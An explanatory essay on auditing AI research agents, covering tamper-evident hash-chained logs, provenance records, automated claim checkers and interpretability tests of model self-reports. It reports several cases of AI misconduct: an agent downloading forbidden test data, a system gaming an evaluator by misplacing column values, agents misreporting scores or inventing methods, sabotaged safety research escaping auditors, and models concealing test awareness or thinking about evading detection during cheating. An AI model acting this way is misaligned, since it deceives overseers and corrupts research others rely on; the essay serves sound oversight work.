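DiscoveryAgent's designers ran this test themselves, on one task and with one set of records from each system. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead when they compared errors of similar difficulty, to check whether the errors in its report were simply easier to find. A more important limit is that they falsified only the reports and left the records intact, so an auditor could find every error by comparing the two. That doesn't work if the research itself was faulty. In a genetics project, for example, DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" counted as a relative. The records described this accurately. A later audit caught the mistake, but that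 required knowing that biologists don't define gene families that way. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to detect. Human auditors with full transcripts mostly failed to tell sabotaged safety research from honest work in a test by Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*.

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had DiscoveryAgent's saved records and an audit agent to question. This second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first group.

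The team describes this as a fourteenfold improvement, but the first group wasn't allowed to use any AI tools, and few researchers would now review a codebase without them. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from the records and how much from having an AI assistant. Even the better group missed about nine in ten of the errors.

The most convincing result came from real use. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded the test data it was supposed to avoid. An audit agent traced suspicious predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team returned to the state saved at the end of the previous round, blocked the relevant websites and continued the run. Without that saved state, they would probably have had to discard the whole run.

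### Making a log hard to alter

An audit is of little use if someone has edited the log. A developer could delete an embarrassing message before handing over the log, and so could an agent with permission to change its own files. A hash chain makes such edits detectable.

A hash function turns any text into a short number, its hash. A small change to the text gives a completely different hash, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find another text with the same one. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

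h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the i-th entry in the log and h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces numbers with up to 78 digits, so a toy version is easier to follow. It removes the decimal point from each score, adds 31 times the previous hash and takes the remainder after dividing the sum by 997. The chain starts from h₀ = 5.

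| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone changes run 2 to 72.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 scored 71.2 | 31 × 5 + 712 = 867 | 867 | 867 |
| Run 2 scored 70.8 | 31 × 867 + 708 = 27,585 | 666 | 686 |
| Run 3 scored 72.1 | 31 × 666 + 721 = 21,367 | 430 | 53 |

Changing the second score changes the last hash from 430 to 53, even though nobody edited the third entry. Anyone who knows that the log should end in 430 can detect the edit. The toy function is too weak for real use, because a forger could get back to 430 by also changing the third score to 10.1. With SHA-256, there is no publicly known practical way to restore the original final hash after an edit like this.

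The forger could recalculate the whole chain and claim that 53 was always the right answer. So the owner of the log has to give the last hash to an outsider as soon as possible. A timestamping service can sign it together with the date and time. If the service signed 430 at five o'clock on Friday, a log that ends in 53 is not the one that existed then. The service sees only the hash, and a proper hash doesn't reveal what is in the log. DiscoveryAgent's version history already has such a chain, because it uses Git, a program that links each saved version to the previous one by its hash. But the owner can rewrite a Git history undetected too, unless an outsider has a copy of the latest hash.

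A matching hash proves that the three entries existed by Friday at five and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. The script behind run 3 may have printed 72.1 without training anything, or someone may have typed in all three scores at half past four. The hash also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an unrecorded fourth run wouldn't appear in the chain. A developer could also keep a separate chain for each of ten runs and reveal only one, so the start of every run needs a timestamp as well.

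*Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026), which deals with sealed records of agents' work, sensibly reports whether a record is intact separately from whether it supports the claims. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) notes that a record can faithfully preserve a biased benchmark. It proposes storing just an identifier and hash for most files, and detailed evidence only for selected claims, so that sealing a large run doesn't take too many resources.

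Timestamps would also help people who think an AI company has taken their idea. If the Copenhagen team had timestamped the hashes of its drafts, it could now prove when it knew about the repeats, without having had to show anyone the drafts before the dispute began.

### Who should see the log?

Publishing every transcript would let anyone check an account, but it could also expose patients' records or a colleague's unpublished data. This can happen unintentionally, because agents copy whatever they open into their transcripts. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* warns that such logs can retain sensitive material and details that identify people, and recommends restricting access, collecting less and limiting how long the logs are kept.

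Companies also want to protect their prompts and harnesses, and competitors could train models on published reasoning. Some logs are dangerous because an agent may write working attacks while looking for weaknesses in software. An honest account should mention the failed attempts, but these can be as hazardous as the successful one. Publishing logs from benchmark runs can reveal the answers to future models.

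These reasons for withholding transcripts don't apply equally to every project. A mathematical proof search seldom involves private data or dangerous content, so the main reason to withhold its transcripts is commercial. If a developer keeps the evidence secret for commercial reasons, readers may reasonably give less credit to a claim that the AI worked autonomously. Several prominent benchmarks for coding agents already publish their logs.

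When there is a real reason for secrecy, Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Redaction would break the simple chain above, because nobody can recalculate a hash from blacked-out text. To avoid this, the developer can hash each entry separately, build the chain from those hashes, and publish an entry's hash in place of its text. Outsiders can still check the chain, and an auditor with the full text can confirm that it matches the published hashes.

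For ART, a trusted outside auditor could read all the sessions and report when the repeats first appeared, what the agents had seen by then and what people had told them. Anthropic could keep the transcripts private, but it would have to let the auditor choose which sessions to read, because an auditor who sees only the company's selection can confirm little more than the public can. The auditor should also interview the scientists and ask for the earlier prompts and pilot runs. The published report should list the files received, the scanner's error rates and the number of unflagged messages a person read.

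Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor doesn't depend on the developer for money or future access. The auditor would also need a capable language model to search hundreds of millions of tokens. Sending one company's secret transcripts to a competitor's model would disclose them to the competitor, and using the company's own model would mean using Claude to check a claim about Claude. An open-weight model on the auditor's own computers avoids both problems, if it does well enough on a hand-labelled sample.

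## How can each claim be traced to the run that produced it?

Even with a complete and unaltered log, an auditor may have trouble checking a single number. Suppose a paper reports that a new method reaches 84.7% accuracy. The agent's files may hold thousands of numbers, several of them 84.7, and the auditor has to find the one the paper used and the run that produced it. A provenance record links each reported number to its entry in the files and to its run, so the auditor doesn't have to search.

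### From dataset to sentence

The usual vocabulary for provenance is PROV, a 2013 model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM*, the document that defines the model, has W3C's formal endorsement. PROV describes the history of a thing in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is the thing itself, such as a dataset, a file or a sentence. An activity, in Dublin Core's summary of the standard, happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is responsible for an activity or an entity. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the researcher and the AI are both agents.

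For the 84.7%, the record might look like this:

| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, version 3 | Cleaning | Public image collection | Researcher |
| Results file with the entry "accuracy: 0.847" | Training run 7 | Dataset version 3, training script | AI agent |
| Results table with 84.7% | Table-making script | Results file | AI agent |
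| "The new method reaches 84.7% accuracy" | Writing | Results table | Model that wrote the paper |

PROV has names for the links. Run 7 *used* the dataset, the results file *was generated by* run 7, and the sentence *was derived from* the table. An auditor can trace the sentence back to the data by reading upwards from the last row.

Now suppose run 7 trained the baseline and the agent put its score in the wrong row of the results table. Every link in the record is still true, since the sentence came from the table and the table came from the file. But the file doesn't support the sentence, which is about the new method, and PROV has no standard relation for "supports". *From Fluent to Verifiable* also objects that both PROV and agents' logs record what a system ran but not which evidence backs each claim. This gap is serious because most of the unsupported numbers in AI-written papers seem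 to be real numbers from the wrong place.

### A checker for finished papers

Few agents leave even a PROV record, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the source of each number after the paper is finished. The checker is an ordinary program without a language model, so it gives the same answer every time and can show the file entry each answer is based on.

The checker first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It keeps the text around each number, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then collects the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number there may not have come from an experiment.

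Next, it looks for entries with the right value. A number v with d decimal places matches a file entry u if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d),

which means that u rounds to v. For percentages the checker also tries 100 × u, so that 8.04% can match 0.0804.

Many wrong entries pass this test, so the checker also scores how well each entry's context fits the sentence:

s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of content words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of content words in the entry's label, line and file path. |C ∩ E| is the number of words in both sets, and |C ∪ E| is the number in either. For example, if C has eight words, E has six and they share three, the score is 3 ÷ (√11 × √8) ≈ 0.32. If they share only one, it is 1 ÷ (√13 × √8) ≈ 0.10. The number's score, S, is the highest score of any matching entry, excluding long lists of raw data.

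A high score can still be a coincidence if a folder contains hundreds of similar results with similar labels. To guard against this, the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different value. It makes them by moving the last digit up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score S or more) ÷ (1 + 10).

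The checker certifies the number only if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, p is 1/11 (about 0.09) if none does as well as the real number and 2/11 (about 0.18) if one does, so the real number has to beat all ten.

In one paper, an agent wrote that an entropy rises to "0.8749 bits". Two file entries match this value. The better match, 0.87487, is labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scores 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. In another paper, an agent gave 0.1000 as the result of an encoder, a component that processes sensor readings. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match is a training setting and scores only 0.11. The checker leaves the number uncertified. Human annotators who hadn't seen these verdicts agreed with them, tracing 0.8749 to its source and labelling 0.1000 as a number from the wrong source.

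### How well the checker works

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators could trace 78 of those 85 (92%) to the right source. The sample over-represented certified numbers, so the team estimates that the checker would certify only about 23% of the results in an ordinary paper.

Most of the uncertified numbers were also sound, so "uncertified" does not mean "false". After weighting, the annotators could trace 57% of them in one sample and 72% in the other. In a paper with 100 results, the checker would certify about 23, roughly two of them wrongly. Of the other 77, between 44 and 55 would be sound.

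The narrow margin in the encoder case helps explain why the checker misses so many sound numbers. In 13 of the 37 misses that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, the checker had found the right entry, but the score fell just below 0.12, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the words about the others reduced the overlap. In 18, a different entry scored better, and in six, the decoys scored as well as the real value because the files held a dense grid of similar results. The descriptive labels that the team recommends would probably fix many of these misses.

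The simpler test, which accepts any number that appears somewhere in the files, let through 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Most of the improvement came from scoring the context, which raised the share of accepted numbers that were sound from 77% to 92% on the labelled results. The decoys didn't raise that share further, and they made the checker reject some sound numbers. But they reduced the share of deliberately falsified values it accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if an agent invented its results.

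A language model accepted more of the sound results than the checker did, but also more of the unsupported ones. The team gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. On 129 results that the team hadn't used for tuning, Claude accepted 91 of the 94 sound ones, while the checker accepted 51. Across all 211 results, Claude accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers and the checker accepted seven. All 19 were among the 47 misattributed numbers, and Claude rejected all six that had no source. Claude seems to accept a number when a plausible entry has the right value, even if a closer look at the label would show that the entry is a different statistic.

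When both accepted a number, they were right 51 times out of 52. The team recommends letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. That is sensible, but all these figures come from one benchmark whose agents wrote their papers in LaTeX and saved results in text files. Results stored in a database would need a different program.

### Google's chain of evidence

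If a system records which result each claim comes from as it writes, a later checker doesn't have to guess. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research system that follows a rule called chain of evidence, under which every claim must lead through recorded links to a source. A citation must lead to a real publication that fits the description, a number to a recorded output, and a description of the method to the code. A conclusion must follow from the numbers and methods behind it. Google's announcement of the system, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), divides the rule into two requirements, that every claim has a chain and that the chain actually supports the claim.

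The language model that writes the paper also links its claims to their sources. It starts with an outline and tags every factual claim in it with a source, such as a line in the experimental log, a score file or a cited paper. A program checks that the source exists and that the main score matches the best run. The model then revises the outline, writes the paper section by section and tags its sentences again. A verifier compares each number with the log line in its tag, and the model corrects or removes sentences that fail. The model removes the tags at the end, so someone who has only the finished paper can't use them to find the sources.

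In 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627 (98%) to the log. Meng and colleagues found at most two to four real mismatches among the other 12. But the test is lenient, because a number passes if it is within 5% of the recorded value. A paper could report 87.4% accuracy when the logged value is 84.7%, a relative difference of 3.2%, and still pass. In machine learning, a gap of that size is often enough to change which method looks better.

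The team also audited the papers without using the tags, along with 60 papers by four other systems. All five systems used the same Gemini model on the same five computer engineering problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data through cloud networks.

| System | Main score reproduced | References that don't exist | Method description matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, open-ended version | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
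| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

A writing model with no reliable link to the code can report the wrong score or invent a method. The AI Scientist's writing model received results from every stage of the search, and in four papers it reported the score of a different version from the one submitted. One of these papers gives a score of 25.39, from a side experiment, while the submitted code scores 22.79. AutoResearchClaw's writing model received data about the experiments but not about how the final program worked, and it made up algorithms to go with the results.

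The audit supports recording evidence early, but ScientistOne's designers ran it, and it compares whole systems that differ in many other ways, so it can't show how much of ScientistOne's advantage comes from the tags. Meng and colleagues also warn that the tasks suited The AI Scientist badly, which makes its figure for method descriptions hard to compare with the others. The AI Scientist has no chain of evidence, but it did as well as ScientistOne on references because both systems take their citations from a database instead of the model's memory.

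### Claims as items in the record

ScientistOne attaches evidence to sentences. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, by Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, instead proposes giving each claim its own entry in the record, with an identifier and a history. The research system would log an event whenever it created, changed, judged or discarded something. The record would keep links to a claim's origin separate from links to its supporting evidence, which would fill the gap in PROV.

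The proposal includes the example of an agent that reports an improvement of 4.2 percentage points when its experiment shows less or none. The record would build up like this:

| Step | Event | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent saves its experiment log | Identifier, hash and location of the measurements |
| 2 | The agent writes a draft | Identifier and hash |
| 3 | A program extracts a claim from the draft | Link from claim to draft, version of the program |
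| 4 | The claim gets its own entry | Its text, the log it relies on, and the exact row and value |
| 5 | A checker compares the claim with the log | Which checker did so |
| 6 | The checker returns "unsupported" | The claimed value and the recorded one |

A reviewer could then list every unsupported claim in a paper without reading the log. The record would also keep human instructions and rejected candidates, so it could show some of the steering and selection that papers leave out. It would be easy to convert to PROV, with stored items as entities, the steps that produce them as activities, and people and tools as agents.

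So far this is only a design. Yin and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with such a record, but report no test. *Paper Pilot* (2026), another proposal for linking claims to evidence, also defines the fields of its record without implementing them. The checker from Alfaqeeh and colleagues comes closest to a working version of steps 3 to 6, and it doesn't require agents to change how they work.

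### Recording hypotheses and prompts

Hypotheses need a date and a source, just as numbers do. In the invented picture-classifier run, the agent made up its hypothesis after the test. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes an agent register each hypothesis along with the probability that it is true and a reason for that number. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. The software lets it declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it shelves it and gives a reason. The registry keeps all earlier entries, with the same protection against alteration as a hash-chained log.

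Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about crystals. The agent had to determine which structures a particular simulation model favours in a family of compounds, and why. It registered 10 to 20 hypotheses for each question and gave each a final status. One was a textbook explanation based on how electrons are arranged in the atoms. The agent gave it a probability of 0.50, lowered this to 0.14 after tests and rejected it. The probability of a revised version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Most papers would mention neither explanation, but readers can find both in the registry, along with the evidence against them.

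The team also ran an ordinary planning agent with the same language model and simulation tools, which spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The comparison is weak because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The results show that a capable model will use the protocol, while a weaker one may not. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran its calculations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. No one has yet tested whether the registry helps auditors catch more errors or makes the agent's conclusions right more often.

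None of these systems was designed mainly to record what people do. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the use of AI as a research object, to be archived with the data and code. The archive would hold the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts, the outputs and the changes people made to them. A short card would summarise this for reviewers.

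For their demonstration, Binkyte and colleagues had a small Llama model draft a literature review from notes that people had written on each paper. The prompt told the model to use no other sources, to mark any claim the notes didn't support, and to list the papers behind each claim. The software recorded the model calls, but the card's statement that people had verified every claim relies on the researchers' own report. They say the demonstration shows feasibility and that a study with human reviewers is still needed.

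They would also let researchers leave out exploratory exchanges that had no material influence on the results. Without some limit, the archive would become unmanageable. But the researchers would decide what was material, so they could leave out exchanges in which they steered the AI.

### When the model writes the record

Tracing a claim to a record helps only if the record is right. ScientistOne traces its numbers to an experimental log that the agent solving the problem keeps as it works. Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude notes of this kind from their evidence. The 98% therefore shows that the papers match the log, but not that the log records the runs accurately. The evidence for the main scores is better, because the audit reran the code and reproduced all 12.

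ScientistOne has no such protection for its descriptions of methods. Its verifier checks them by looking for similar wording in the log. In one paper, the system claimed to have built a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. If the agent had noted an ambitious idea in its log and then built something simpler, the verifier could have accepted the note as evidence for the claim, though Meng and colleagues don't say that this happened.

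People make the same mistake. Meng and Pfister's announcement gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what the competing systems wrote, but the paper attributes the case to ScientistOne. The three nonexistent references in AutoResearchClaw's papers came from a reading list that its developers had compiled by hand. They had given a real paper the wrong title, and the system copied the error into three papers.

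The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol relies even more on the model. The agent chooses the probabilities, and for calculations it also certifies that its own evidence is good enough to change them. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may not have tested them hard enough. They suggest using programs or an independent auditor to validate the evidence.

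An independent auditor also needs independent evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* points out that agents reviewing a paper often see the same records as the agent that wrote it, so they check whether the paper is consistent but miss earlier errors. In the example with 40 settings, a provenance record that started from the second summary would appear to confirm the false reason.

The harness should write as much of the record of each run as it can. Only the model can supply the reason for a choice, so the harness should save that reason when the model first gives it.

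### Claims without a number

A program can compare 84.7 with 87.4, but it can't easily test whether a method is "near-optimal". Exaggerations like this got past ScientistOne's verifier. An automated reviewer gave three ScientistOne papers on the same problem scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute such spreads partly to overstated wording, which the verifier doesn't cover. Claims in the more successful papers were more careful, though based on the same kind of data.

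A conclusion can be wrong even when all the numbers behind it are right. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes an experiment in which The AI Scientist was supposed to reduce the resources used in training without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did resource use, and its paper presented this as an improvement in efficiency. Each number could have had a perfect provenance record. To catch the error, a checker would need the original goal in the record and some way of comparing it with the conclusion.

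ScientistOne's audit tests whether each cited paper exists, and its verifier uses a language model to judge whether the paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it. Abstracts often leave out the conditions under which a result holds, so a citation can pass both checks and still be misleading.

Some qualitative claims become easier to trace if the author states the rule behind them. Yin and colleagues mention an autonomous laboratory whose claims about new materials led to a dispute and later a correction. If the record had linked each claim to the sample, the measurement, the comparison database and the rule for calling a material new, critics could have seen which of these was at fault, though they might still have disagreed about the rule.

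### A sound record of a bad experiment

One of ScientistOne's own results passed every check but was worthless. The task was to rearrange a table of data so that a language model could process it faster. Models can reuse earlier work when successive rows begin with the same text, so the score depends on how much text the rows share at the start. ScientistOne's code ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then put the original column names back, so some values ended up under the wrong headings. The evaluator counted the rows and characters but didn't check whether each value was still in its own column.

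The score was reproducible, and the audit counted the paper as clean because only one of five LLM judges objected to the code. Two other systems found the same trick independently. ScientistOne used tricks on this task more often when Meng and colleagues let it try more versions of each solution. A later check flagged almost none of its solutions with four tries, about half with eight and 70% with 20, although the team ran each setting only once.

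Scientists who use such tools have found that provenance makes checking easier but doesn't replace it. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute tried Claude Science, Anthropic's research assistant, for literature reviews. Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that the tool clearly recorded how it had derived each fact, which Lecoq valued. It still made occasional mistakes, and his team had to check the reviews carefully. A fact with a complete record can also come from a poor study. Lecoq found that the tool needed instructions to weigh the quality of the papers it cited, and even then he thought it needed more work.

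## Can looking inside the model confirm its account?

Transcripts and provenance records contain only what became text or a file during the run. A model also does a great deal of calculation before it produces each token, which no log records. Interpretability researchers study this calculation by recording the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token the model reads. They look for features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to particular content, such as a place name. They then strengthen, weaken or swap features to see whether the output changes.

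In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether an answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku depended on a step the model hadn't written down. They gave it the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". Internal features representing Texas were active before the answer, but they could have been a by-product. When the team suppressed them and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer did depend on an intermediate step about the state.

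### Adding 36 and 59

The same team asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get the 9.

The features show two other calculations running side by side, with no step that corresponds to carrying a 1. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so that is the answer.

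The model also uses the last-digit feature outside arithmetic, so the team tested it there. In one citation, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. It predicted 1995, the sum of the two. When the team replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that such features determine the last digit, although the team made the swap in a citation and not in the original sum.

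Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Training shaped its internal calculation directly, but it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating the explanations in its training text. The problem and the answer were in its context window when it gave the false account, so compaction didn't cause the error. Better notes wouldn't have prevented it either, because the steps the model actually used were never written as text.

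The model's explanation works as a justification, since carrying does give 95, and Reichenbach might have accepted it as a rational reconstruction. But it would mislead anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because they would look for errors in the carrying. If the two calculations combine as simply as described above, an estimate of 89 instead of 92 would make 85 the nearest number ending in 5, and the answer would be ten too low.

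This is one example from a small model released in 2024, and the team presents its case studies as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are. The model also answered without writing out any steps. If it had written them, they could have helped produce the answer.

### The repeats in the phage DNA

Yoon and colleagues used internal evidence to support a claim about a discovery. They attribute Claude's recognition of the ART repeats to "specific Mythos 5 internal signals that respond to repeated DNA". One of the six researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen, also worked on the addition study.

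A language model that says it saw the repeats "by eye" can only mean that it recognised them while reading the DNA, before any program had searched for them. The transcript can confirm that order, but it can't rule out that the model guessed or half-remembered them from training. Looking inside the model might show whether its activity responded to the repeats.

How much it shows depends on what "attributable" rests on. A signal that rises whenever DNA repeats may be a by-product, as the Texas features could have been. The evidence is much stronger if suppressing the signal stops the model from reporting repeats, and if activating it makes the model report repeats in DNA that has none. Even then, the claim that internal signals led to the discovery of ART combines three conclusions that need different evidence:

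| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 can detect repeats in DNA | The signal responds to many repeated sequences but not to scrambled copies, and the model stops reporting repeats when researchers suppress it | Whether the model used this ability in the search |
| It detected the repeats in this run | The signal is active in the original session, at the array, before the "by eye" remark | Whether memory or a hint also contributed to the remark |
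| Detecting them led to the discovery | Agents restarted from that moment usually report the array, but seldom do so with the signal suppressed | Whether another agent or a repeat-finding program would have found the array later |

Mythos 5 can very likely detect repeats. Recognising a sequence it has already seen makes text easier for a model to predict, and even models trained only on proteins have mechanisms for this. The ability alone is therefore weak evidence about what happened in September.

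Anthropic could check whether the model detected the repeats in this run by feeding the session back into Mythos 5 and measuring the signal at the array. It would not need activations recorded at the time, because a model with the same weights, given exactly the same text, repeats the same calculation apart from small rounding differences. The company would need everything that was in the context at that point, including the reasoning.

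It is harder to show that the signal caused the discovery. Agents don't do the same thing every time, so researchers would have to restart the session many times with and without the signal. If 16 of 20 normal restarts reported the array and only 3 of 20 did with the signal suppressed, the signal would be important, though not necessary. Researchers would also need a control that suppressed an unrelated signal equally strongly, to check whether the agent failed simply because the intervention had made it worse at reading DNA.

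The strength of an intervention also affects what it shows. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues made the model give a synonym where it would have given an opposite, but they had to activate the synonym features at six times their natural strength. That result shows what the features can do to the output, but it is weaker evidence of what they did at their natural strength.

Recognising a repeat was also only part of finding ART. The agent had to be looking at the raw DNA beside that enzyme and decide that the repeats were worth following up. A model trained on biology has almost certainly read many times that the discovery of CRISPR began with odd repeats, which may be why the agent called the array "spectacular". A signal for repeated DNA would explain why the array stood out but not why it seemed important. It also wouldn't show whether the Copenhagen team had seen the array first.

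### Asking the model about its own state

These measurements would be less necessary if models could observe their own internal activity and report it accurately. To test whether they can, researchers need cases where they already know the correct report. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such cases by planting concepts in nine Claude models.

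For example, he recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. The difference is a pattern that roughly represents "all caps". He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, and related it to loudness or shouting. It said so before the pattern had affected its writing, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

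Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the best of the models, noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials, when he injected it at the most effective layer and strength. The production models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, and that the model says "no" in the other 80% of these. Then

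0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%

of its "no" answers would be wrong. A model's statement that nothing else influenced its choice would be similarly weak evidence, even if it reported natural influences as well as it reported planted ones.

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell which words are its own. He inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into the model's activations for the text before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

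This is encouraging because it means the model used its earlier activity as well as the text. It also shows that a model can sincerely claim an intention that someone else planted. A more basic problem for an agent writing up a long run is that earlier activations are available only for text still in the context window. After compaction, the model computes new activations from the summary, so those from the original decision are gone. A model that writes up another model's experiments never had the original activations.

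Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, changes when the internal state changes, and doesn't depend on the model reading its own earlier output. He also requires the model to have registered the state as a thought before putting it into words, though his experiments don't show this directly. "I carried the 1" fails on accuracy. "I chose setting 27 because it scored highest" might be accurate but still not count, because the agent could have read the reason in its own log. A reason taken from the log is perfectly good for a methods section, and introspection is needed only for reasons the model never wrote down.

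He also warns that a correct report can contain invented details. For example, Opus 4.1 described the all-caps pattern as "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment could confirm.

### Newer tests and training

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) points out that injecting a pattern might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. The 100 trials without false alarms don't exclude this, because they contained no injection to cause such a bias. A general bias towards "yes" wouldn't lead a model to name the right concept, but injecting a concept could make the model more likely to name that concept even if the model noticed nothing.

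*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* answers part of this objection by examining how models detect an injection. It traces detection to calculations spread across several directions in the activations, which is more than a simple push towards "yes". The ability appears in later stages of training, after the initial training on text. Removing the patterns associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained pattern improved it by about 75%.

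Developers can train models to detect injected concepts. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fine-tuned model identified concepts injected at a single token with 85% accuracy and no false positives, compared with about 20% accuracy for the best models without this training. The paper didn't test whether the training helps models recognise words that aren't their own, and a model could learn to recognise injections without any wider awareness of itself. It would be harder to train a model to give its true reasons for choosing a dataset, because the trainer would have to know those reasons to reward the right answer.

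A model can also deny something that its activations reveal. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that said nobody had injected a concept into its earlier context, although readings from its middle layers clearly showed that it had detected one. The signal weakened in the last layers, before the model answered. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in AI models, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false positives increased by only 0.6%. The prompt can thus change what a model reports about an earlier state. Even with the better prompt, the answers carried only 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, while perfect identification would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely.

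Models may be unable to report some of their internal activity, however they are questioned. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) presents evidence that models can report and reason with only part of their internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. The two calculations behind 36 + 59 would fit the automatic part, though the addition study used an older model. If the division holds generally, better training could make models more candid about what they can report but wouldn't give them access to the rest.

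### Translating activations into words

Researchers can also have a language model describe another model's activations, without asking that model anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the text leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions.

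Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic also reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. An account that left this out would be misleading, and readers might never be able to tell from its text.

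In the example with 40 settings, the method could help explain why the agent wrote the false sentence about theoretical grounds, if all the scores were still in its context at the time. A description of the agent's activations that included picking the best score would suggest that training was the cause, while one that included only theory would make gap-filling more likely.

But the descriptions are also AI-written accounts, and they can be wrong. Training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately and doesn't explicitly reward faithful text. The first copy could invent a detail that the second learns to ignore, and a human reader wouldn't know to ignore it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases with other methods.

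### How much of a run can researchers explain?

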